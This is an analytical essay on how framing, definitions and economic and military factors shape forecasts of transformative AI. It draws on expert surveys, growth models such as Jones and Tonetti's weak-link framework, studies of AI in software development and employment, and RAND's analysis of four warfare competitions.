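Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to ask how much work machines could do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI systems could collectively do a given percentage of human tasks at least as well as a typical human, and defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do. They left the terms "transformative AI" and "AGI" out of the questionnaire.

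The median respondent gave even odds of automating 50 per cent of tasks within 10 years (by 2028), 90 per cent within 25 (by 2043) and 99 per cent within 50 (by 2068). The step from 90 to 99 per cent takes 25 years, as long as the rise to 90 per cent from the 21.5 per cent of tasks that the median respondent thought AI could already do. The same people gave all of these forecasts, so the 40 years between "half" and "nearly all" do not come from asking different groups. They answered on successive pages in ascending order and could see what had changed from one question to the next.

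The requirement that one system do everything may have pushed the Metaculus forecasts later, and the same survey gives a rough estimate of its effect. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about a single broadly capable system instead of a collection of specialised ones, the median for 90 per cent of tasks rose from 25 years to 32.5. The median for 99 per cent stayed at 50 years, apparently because respondents thought a single system would be able to do almost everything by the time a collection of specialised ones could.

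These numbers are medians of individual answers, and the means are much later. For 90 per cent of tasks, the median wait is 25 years and the mean is 65, because a minority gave extremely late dates. A journalist could report either figure without making an arithmetical error. Fifteen of the 164 respondents thought that at least one of the scenarios would never happen, and all fifteen ruled out the 99 per cent scenarios.

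Counting unique tasks gives a rare task the same weight as one that occupies millions of people, so "50 per cent of tasks" might be much more or much less than half of all work. Still, readers of these forecasts know roughly what share of human work the respondents had in mind, which they would not know from the phrase "transformative AI".

### What listing the parts does to a judgement

Psychologists found long before these surveys that the description of an event affects how probable people think it is. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out the best-known account, support theory, in 1994. On their theory people do not judge events directly. They judge descriptions, and each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

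P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for each description. Support tends to rise when a description lists its parts, because the list reminds people of possibilities that they had overlooked or underweighted.

In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford undergraduates for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. The average answer for "natural causes" was 58 per cent. When they split natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers were 22, 18 and 33 per cent. These add up to 73 per cent, so naming two specific causes raised the estimate for the same category by 15 percentage points.

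A list of possibilities can move an AI forecast in either direction, depending on which answer it supports. Suppose that "transformative AI by 2050" and "no transformative AI by 2050" each have a support of 50, which gives a probability of 50 per cent. A questionnaire that lists several routes to transformative AI, such as automated science, automated jobs and new weapons, might raise the support for "yes" to 75. The probability of "yes" then becomes 75/125, or 60 per cent, and the forecast date moves earlier.

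Full automation of labour fails if even one occupation remains, so a list of occupations is a list of ways the answer could be "no". In support theory, if the list raises support for "no" from 50 to 75 while support for "yes" stays at 50, the probability of "yes" falls to 50/125, or 40 per cent, and the forecast date moves later. Respondents in the AI Impacts surveys who had considered particular occupations did give later dates, but it is an inference that support theory explains this. Grace and colleagues mention thinking through examples as one possible cause among several, and they did not set out to test the theory. Later psychologists also found that, contrary to the theory, listing untypical examples can lower a judged probability, so a questionnaire that described only far-fetched routes to transformative AI might make it seem less likely.

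The conjunction fallacy is a related error. People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone when the combination makes a better story, even though this is impossible. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the probability of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high.

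In AI forecasting, this error would raise the probabilities people assign to detailed scenarios and bring forward the dates they predict. The 2023 survey may contain an example. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. They asked another 661 respondents how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI systems. The first question already covers that possibility, so the second probability should be no higher, yet the median was 10 per cent and the mean was 19.4 per cent. The much smaller 2022 round produced the same pattern.

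The fallacy is a natural explanation, because the loss-of-control question names a cause and the general question does not. The evidence from the latest round, in 2024, is less clear. Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3 per cent for the general question and 18.2 per cent for all three versions together. The loss-of-control version may no longer have drawn higher answers, or a lower mean on the remaining version may have offset them.

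Scenario questions are even more prone to this problem. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which summarises results from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, reports that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. A reader of the summary thought it had probably misreported the answers, so the figure should be treated with caution. If it is the probability that all four things will happen, it can be no higher than the probability of the least likely one, and experts asked about the cancer cures alone might well have given less than 23 per cent. But some experts may have treated the four feats as illustrations and judged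 only whether progress would be fast, in which case the figure is not a forecast of the feats.

The two psychological effects can therefore push a compound forecast in opposite directions. A vivid account of success tends to make the whole outcome seem likely, while a list of the things that must go right draws attention to what could go wrong. Anyone who wants to know how a forecast of AGI came about should look at what respondents read just before they answered, as well as the definition.

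### How much of the disagreement is about words

Some apparent disputes disappear when the definitions are compared. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers on AGI, which it defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 per cent answered that such a system already exists. The poll is small, and it is unclear how the researchers were selected. Someone could agree with that group and still accept 2042 for HLMI, because "a wide range" is much easier to meet than "every task" and the Cybernews definition does not mention cost.

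The surveys support Sarma and colleagues' view that definitions do not explain all the disagreement about AGI, and they also suggest that much of the variation in answers is not disagreement. When randomly chosen halves of the same population answer 2040 and 2057 about the same event, the gap comes from neither rival views nor different uses of words. Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question supplied. A better definition would not fix this, but averaging over several forms of the question, as Grace and colleagues do, at least keeps any one form from deciding the result.

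The clearest evidence of real disagreement comes from surveys that asked different groups the same question and got median dates more than twenty years apart. Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013, and their median date for a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person was 2040. More than 40 per cent of the respondents came from groups devoted to AGI, and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later put the same question to a larger sample of specialists for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The median was 2065 among AI researchers, 2061 among roboticists and 2039 among readers of a news article about a poker-playing program.

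Forecasts also differ by respondents' background within a single survey. In the 2023 AI Impacts round, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than everyone else. Of the respondents who answered a question about such differences, 56 per cent believed that their view of when HLMI would arrive differed at least moderately from the typical AI researcher's.

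These surveys show that precise wording does not remove all disagreement, though none of them measures how much of the disagreement is verbal. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. Few forecasting questions name a clearer event. A quarter of the experts still put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

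## Why economic effects need separate forecasts

Two people who define AGI in the same words can still give different dates if one is thinking about a machine and the other about the economy. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts often run together:

- A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system.
- Companies have deployed the capability once it is part of widely used products or ways of working.
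- Society has begun to change once productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states measurably shift on a large scale.

Suppose a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, since computer scientists usually forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while economists forecast when it will affect the economy. Averaging the two dates gives about 2037, which doesn't predict either event.

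The last stage groups productivity and jobs with national security, although a cyberattack could do serious damage as soon as the capability exists, well before productivity or employment changes.

### The lag after electrification

Economists mainly disagree about how long the economy takes to respond once firms have the technology. The usual precedent is electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the factories' layout. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which often meant waiting for the old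 plant to wear out.

The RAND review gives three reasons why AI may not repeat this history. Cloud services can deliver software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and sufficiently capable AI systems might help with their own deployment. The first two reasons are weaker than they look because the electrification lag began when factories adopted the technology, so getting AI to users quickly does not shorten the equivalent period. A firm can give every employee a chatbot in an afternoon and still take years to work out which approvals, departments and job descriptions it no longer needs. Only the third reason applies to this slower part of the process.

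### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the argument from diffusion furthest. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently. The first atomic bomb was a milestone because nobody could doubt that it worked and it affected the world immediately. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

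They argue that AI affects the economy only after people have developed useful products, trained staff, reorganised firms and settled the relevant laws and norms. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet, and they expect the same of AI. Their longer paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, makes the full case. They also doubt that a long-run boom will follow automatically. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3 per cent a year and was remarkable mainly because it lasted, while the internet "barely had any impact on GDP".

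It follows that no property of an AI system can determine when its effects will occur. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which they think describes the state of the world rather than a machine. For instance, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They expect society to refuse, in which case AI could not do the whole job however capable it became. They add that until AI has spread widely, nobody can build a test realistic enough to show whether a system could automate real work.

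The essay makes two separate claims. The first, that capability alone does not determine when effects arrive, is hard to dispute, though a capability forecast still gives the earliest possible date for any effect that depends on that capability. The second, that diffusion will take decades, is an empirical forecast based on a handful of past technologies that, unlike AI, could not write their own manuals or train their own users.

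Whether they are right about employment also depends on how capable AI becomes. They doubt that AGI would cause sudden mass unemployment, because they expect people to move to tasks that firms have not yet automated. This is plausible for AI that does most of the valuable work. The argument is much weaker if AI reaches high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because machines would then be better and cheaper at the new tasks too.

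### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

An AI system might be able to redesign the office that uses it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. The RAND review attributes this reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, among others. Very capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own deployment. Competition between firms and between states would add pressure to adopt them quickly.

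AI companies are the most likely place for this to happen first. They can use a new model before anyone else, much of their work is programming, and they can reorganise without customers' permission. Sarma and colleagues note that research could speed up inside these companies before the wider economy changes much, leaving outsiders little to observe. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI might speed up AI research without limit, and they want early-warning systems for it. But they still expect AI to spread elsewhere at human speed, because regulation, liability, public opposition and the need to build robots and infrastructure would remain.

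Much of the evidence available in 2025 favoured slow diffusion. In a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Research on the Danish labour market found that AI had minimal effects up to early 2024. Both results concern models that are now old. Flat economic statistics are also weak evidence about the long run, because general-purpose technologies often raise productivity only after a delay, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

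### From automated tasks to growth

Economists use models to turn assumptions about automation into forecasts of growth, and the answers range from almost nothing to an explosion. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is at the cautious end. His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14.4 per cent:

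0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Total factor productivity, which measures output for a given amount of labour and capital, would then be about 0.66 per cent higher after a decade. Jones and Tonetti (2026), two Stanford economists, quote this as less than 0.1 percentage points a year in their preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They also cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Even economists who expect no dramatic break therefore disagree by roughly a factor of ten.

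Acemoglu's multiplication is an approximation that works for small changes and counts each cost saving once. It suits a forecaster who expects AI to make a modest set of existing tasks cheaper. Someone who expects AI to take over most work, or to speed up invention, needs a different model.

### Why automating 80 per cent of the work may not be enough

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI does eight hours of the work instantly. The other two hours remain, so the job runs five times faster, and improving the AI's part further won't make the job any faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

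Jones and Tonetti apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" because a shortage of any one of them holds back total output. How tightly it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. If the tasks that make up a share s of gross domestic product (GDP) become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

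(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The first two rows below are examples from their paper, and the other two apply the same formula to larger shares.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of GDP | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.38 |
| Four-fifths of all tasks | 80% | 1.7 | 5 | 125 |
| Nearly all tasks | 95% | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

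When σ is 0.5, the 80 per cent row gives the same fivefold gain as the ten-hour job. With other values of σ, the same belief about automation implies anything from a 70 per cent gain to a 125-fold one. A forecast of AI capabilities is therefore of little use for predicting growth unless the forecaster also has a view about σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their simulations. They also cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, which is a related but different quantity.

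The formula probably understates the gains in the lower rows. It holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so it leaves out what displaced workers would add by moving into those tasks. An accountant whose job disappears might retrain as a nurse, which would increase the output of a task that AI cannot do.

### The case for explosive growth

Other economists and AI researchers think growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more. Tom Davidson set out the argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed it in 2023. The argument relies on a feedback loop. Twice as many workers with twice as much equipment can make about twice as many goods. They can also make more discoveries, which raise everyone's productivity, so output more than doubles.

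Growth would keep speeding up if societies could turn extra output into extra workers. For most of history they did so to some extent, because more food supported more people, but in modern times families have shrunk as incomes have risen. AI that could replace people in both production and research would let extra output add workers again, since firms can spend their profits on more computers to run it.

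In such a model, each doubling of output can take less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doubling times (20 + 10 + 5 + …) add up to 40 years, at which point the model's output is infinite. Real output cannot be infinite, so this result means that growth would continue until it met a limit the model leaves out, such as energy or materials. Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but did not think high confidence in it was justified.

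The model Jones and Tonetti use contains the same loop, and its growth also explodes once machines can do every essential task. The two sides differ in their assumptions about how much essential work AI will leave to people, and for how long. If a small share stays with people permanently, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at that work, which the simulations set at 0.5 per cent a year.

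On this view, explosive growth is an "all of" event, like full automation of labour (FAOL). A forecaster who accepts this view and expects AI to do 95 per cent of tasks by 2040 still can't say when explosive growth will begin. She needs a separate forecast of when AI will do the remaining 5 per cent, which might include caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old house.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a newer model by Davidson and others. In the newer model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

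### What the weak-link simulations predict

Using American data, Jones and Tonetti found that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, so most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people to machines. In their simulations, private businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. The historical figures are less reliable than their precision suggests, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when each task was automated, which they call a "heroic measurement".

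One simulation continues the pattern of private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been at constant growth. The other simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the rate in the first, so its early dates assume that growth has already departed from its historical path.

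The two simulations differ because of Φ, Jones and Tonetti's measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Φ is 0.95 in the private-business simulation and 2.06 in the computer one. Even 0.95 implies that growth will eventually reach 19 per cent a year, at which output doubles every four years. But growth approaches that rate so slowly that there would be little sign of it by 2075. The same model could support a headline about fifty years of modest growth or one about an eventual boom without precedent.

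The private-business simulation also implies that GDP growth alone would not settle the argument early. It has three versions, in which machines eventually do every task, never do 3 per cent of them, or approach full automation without reaching it. The first ends in explosive growth and the second in near-stagnation, but the growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

Critics object mostly to the assumed pace of automation and the strength of the bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the split between the two camps largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to happen earlier than Jones will consider, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. The post gives the paper's fastest growth for that year as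 13 per cent, but the draft of 29 March 2026 has just under 10 per cent. The paper warns that its numbers may change, so a forecaster who uses one should note which draft it came from.

### More code, but not more use of software

Software development is a good place to look for early effects, since more than 70 per cent of developers reported using AI daily in 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure in a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that colleagues normally check before adding it to the product.

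The company met its target in the tenth month. How large the effect of AI looks depends on the measure:

- Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, about a 20-fold increase.
- Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same months, and 2.09-fold compared with early 2025.
- The study's preferred estimate of AI's own contribution is a 1.46-fold increase.
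- The value of the additional code is unknown, because none of the study's checks measured what it accomplished.

A customer's spending is an AI company's revenue, so forecasts based on this firm would have shown very large gains in AI revenue and smaller, though still good, gains in the firm's output. He and colleagues regard the firm's gains as an upper bound for the industry, because the company did not limit use of the tools and encouraged experiments. Two stricter statistical methods gave smaller effects that might be due to chance, though these methods tend to understate a benefit that grows with practice.

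The age of the code also mattered. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The smaller gain in older code resembles the experience of factory owners who switched to electricity but kept their old shafts and belts. However, the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the study could not fully separate the two explanations.

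The extra code soon created a bottleneck in review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts this kind of problem. It argues that even when AI does 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent that is essential human oversight will ultimately hold back the economy.

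The company's experience only partly supports the prediction. It eased the bottleneck by giving much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise. But that measure would miss faults that take a long time to appear, and nobody yet knows whether the company fixed the bottleneck or is checking code less thoroughly.

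A study of many more developers found that the gains fade between writing code and using it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and measured their commits, which are saved changes to a program. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain rose to 140 per cent once developers also had interactive coding agents, and to 180 per cent with agents that work autonomously.

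These gains had shrunk sharply by the time developers released a product. Across four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume. This offers some support for the weak-link view, although the estimate covers two inputs into software, not the full range of tasks in an economy. A forecast that AI would more than double software output by 2026 would be correct for commits but not for the software people use.

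### Job losses for some young workers

Job loss has also turned out to be several events, though most accounts of transformative AI treat it as a single component. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But in occupations highly exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

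The 19 per cent is a relative figure, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. Some of the gap could come from firms hiring fewer beginners, and some from faster hiring in other occupations. Total employment figures alone would not have shown the gap.

Economists still disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, although the study had controlled for other economic shocks. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economic research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain.

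Those falls began in 2022, which is early for an effect of AI. ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year, and central banks were already raising interest rates. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap has widened steadily since August 2025, which a shock in 2022 would not easily explain. The most reasonable reading is that AI probably contributes to the gap but that the 19 per cent does not measure its effect.

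A question such as "Will AI cause major job losses by 2030?" would need to name an age group, a set of occupations and a comparison. It would also need a way to decide which job losses AI had caused, and that is much harder to write into resolution criteria than a change in employment.

### When bottlenecks make harm arrive first

Weak links delay AI's economic benefits, but not all of its effects. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that they may even speed up the risks. Growth accelerates only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, whereas an attacker can cause great damage by breaking one. His example is an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering being used to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the table above, infinitely productive software adds only about 2 per cent to GDP when σ is 0.5, so the same skill could be very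 dangerous while barely changing the growth figures.

An economist's prediction that an AI-driven boom is far off does not mean that danger is far off too. Sarma and colleagues recommend a different trigger for each kind of policy. Governments can adjust labour and education policy as they observe changes in productivity and employment, but they should base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, even if few people are using them yet.

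## Why military effects need separate forecasts

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security measures on AI capabilities, but add that a new capability matters to the extent that it changes an existing risk, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in computer networks. For many military risks, whether a capability does so depends on much more than AI. A model that flew fighter aircraft better than any pilot would not change an air war until some government had spent years building the aircraft, and its rivals could use that time to build defences.

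The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) separates four contests that AI could affect: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The report is a preliminary assessment of future wars, so most of its findings are projections. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* summarises its reasoning and main figures.

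### Quantity against quality

For decades the United States has bought small numbers of very capable weapons, such as the F-35 fighter at about $80 million each. Burdette and his colleagues think AI could make larger numbers of cheaper aircraft the better choice. They use the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era in which a side's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

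ScienceBlog gives the example of 300 excellent jets, each nine times as lethal as its opponent, against 950 simpler drones:

- Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, and by the same law about 304 of them survive. Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly a nine-to-one advantage over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945, and the RAND team doubts that any side could do much better against a capable enemy.

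Three times as many aircraft are enough to cancel a ninefold advantage in quality. The larger force therefore costs less overall if each of its aircraft costs less than a third as much as an opposing aircraft. AI lowers the cost by replacing the pilot. An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile instead of flying it to keep a pilot in practice.

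CSIS's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* cites an estimate of $25–30 million for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed fighter for the US Air Force. How much cheaper that is depends on what it is compared with. The last column below shows the square of the price ratio, which is how large an advantage in quality the cheaper force could offset on an equal budget.

| Cheaper aircraft | Dearer aircraft | Price ratio | Quality advantage cancelled |
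|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | F-35 | about 3 | about 9 to 1 |
| Robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie | China's crewed J-20 | 4.7 | 22 to 1 |
| CCA | Crewed sixth-generation fighter, original estimate | about 10 | about 100 to 1 |

Against the F-35, the cheaper force only breaks even with the Me 262's advantage. The square law also assumes that all the aircraft can reach the fight and choose their targets. If they arrive a few at a time, strength is closer to quality multiplied by number, and the jets win easily, by 2,700 to 950. Small, short-range drones could have this problem over the Pacific.

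A country that can manufacture quickly and is willing to lose what it makes gains most from this contest. Forecasters should therefore look at factory output, range and price as well as how well AI flies.

### What drones have done in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has not so far demonstrated an autonomous air force. In his September 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre reported that both sides used drones heavily but that people flew most of them by remote control. Such a drone depends completely on its radio link, which the enemy can jam.

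Ukrainian forces later found a partial answer to Russian jamming. According to NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, the American start-up Auterion and the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone arranged to mass-produce drones with "pixel lock" software, which follows a target in the camera image. These drones defeated the jamming because they no longer needed radio guidance. More expensive weapons have had pixel lock since the 1970s, but it later became cheap enough for mass-produced drones. A forecast of AGI would not have helped predict that fall in price.

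ChinaTalk's *Trump's Pivot to Putin*, an interview with the defence journalist Shashank Joshi and with Horowitz, puts Ukraine's hit rate with low-cost precision systems above 80 per cent. The figure is evidence that cheap weapons can be accurate, but it doesn't show how much of that accuracy came from AI. Neither source describes swarms that fight without people.

### Hiding against finding

Many defence analysts expect AI to make hiding almost impossible. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) quotes Christian Brose, head of strategy at the weapons company Anduril, who wrote of a world "becoming one giant sensor". AI helps the searching side because it can combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can.

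Burdette and his colleagues think AI might do more to help the side that is hiding. According to ScienceBlog, they describe "fog of war machines", systems that would direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops while no satellite is overhead. Such a system might reveal some real forces if that added to the confusion. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, has written a book on the same idea. Its publisher stresses that fakery is cheap and predicts a world that favours neither side but rewards "those who seek to confound".

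The searching side must also work out which reports from different sensors concern the same object, a task that War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, calls multisource-multitarget information fusion. If three sensors each report ten vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports. Ten convincing decoys raise the number to about 6 × 10³⁶. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

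NP-hardness is a weaker barrier than it sounds, because it concerns the worst cases. A commander rarely needs the perfect answer, and some cases are easy, such as ruling out a decoy with no engine heat. The RAND team also argues, more convincingly, that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. Better sensors would supply some of the missing information, which the enemy would try to corrupt with better decoys.

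This contest therefore depends on the price and realism of decoys compared with the number and variety of sensors. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws lessons from Ukraine, treats AI as one of six relevant technologies, along with uncrewed systems, commercial sensing, 3D printing, new materials and quantum technology. The outcome could also differ by place, since a tank in a forest and a ship on open water need different disguises. Generative AI is already used to fake text and audio communications, according to Opinio Juris, but a machine that coordinates a whole army's deception remains a projection.

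### Centralised against decentralised command

Burdette and his colleagues expect armed forces to keep "mission command", in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. They don't expect AI to lead to one headquarters directing every unit, or to swarms making all their own decisions. According to ScienceBlog, their reason is that front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't. AI can help both levels reason better without giving either one the other's information.

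Faster communications could narrow that gap, although jamming would widen it again. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) want to keep the gap because they see the difference in information as part of what makes mission command work. They would use AI to condense field reports as they go up the chain of command and to turn them into short guidance for the units below.

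US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) predicts a larger change within mission command. In the older system, staff officers collect, compare and interpret information by hand, step by step. With AI, machines do much more of this work, so it is harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. The book predicts that the advantage will come from systems that keep responsibility clear, show how uncertain they are and adapt faster than the enemy's.

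Neither side automatically gains an advantage in this contest, since both can buy similar software. They mostly have to develop training, procedures and trust, which are hard to observe from outside. Exercises or actual fighting would be better evidence of these than a model's test scores.

### Cyber offence against cyber defence

Attackers currently have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. ScienceBlog reports that Burdette and his colleagues think AI could begin to reverse this by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws.

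Whether AI makes software harder to attack depends on how fast attackers and defenders each improve. Consider a program with 1,000 flaws and an attacker who has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding each one. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is about 63 per cent. If AI removes 90 per cent of the flaws, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. But if AI also makes the attacker ten times better at finding each remaining flaw, it returns to about 63 per cent.

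Defenders also have to replace or repair old software, which hospitals, power stations and armies may keep for decades. Attackers can use a new tool at once. AI could therefore help attackers first and defenders later, in which case a single forecast of "who wins" would be wrong for one of the two periods. The RAND team adds that an AI security system is itself a target, because an enemy who takes it over may control the network it protects.

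*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects the arguments on both sides and deliberately does not predict whether offence or defence will benefit. Forecasters can use tests of AI's attacking skill, such as those by the UK AI Security Institute, but they would also need to know how quickly organisations repair the flaws that AI finds.

### Why Ding and Dafoe expect slow effects

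The four contests concern how forces fight. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that a focus on fighting, and especially on weapons, misses much of what a general-purpose technology does. Such a technology improves many military activities, from communications to logistics, and makes the factories that supply the forces more productive. Both effects take decades, because armed forces must first retrain people, reorganise and wait for related inventions.

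The evidence comes from the electrification of warfare. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar became important only in the Second World War, although it relied on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888. By 1960, electrical equipment made up 30 per cent of the cost of British warships.

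Ding and Dafoe compare this with the submarine, a powerful but narrow technology. The US Navy introduced what historians generally consider the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Submarines had few civilian uses and needed only a small group of specialists.

The comparison also suggests that a country's military benefits more from a technology when the domestic industry behind it is strong. Before the First World War, Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines, and its best classes were as good as their foreign counterparts. It had also pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But its electrical industry was weak and depended on imported parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders. Russia lost the battle, and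 100,000 of its men were captured. Britain, which had a much stronger electrical industry, became very good at intercepting enemy signals.

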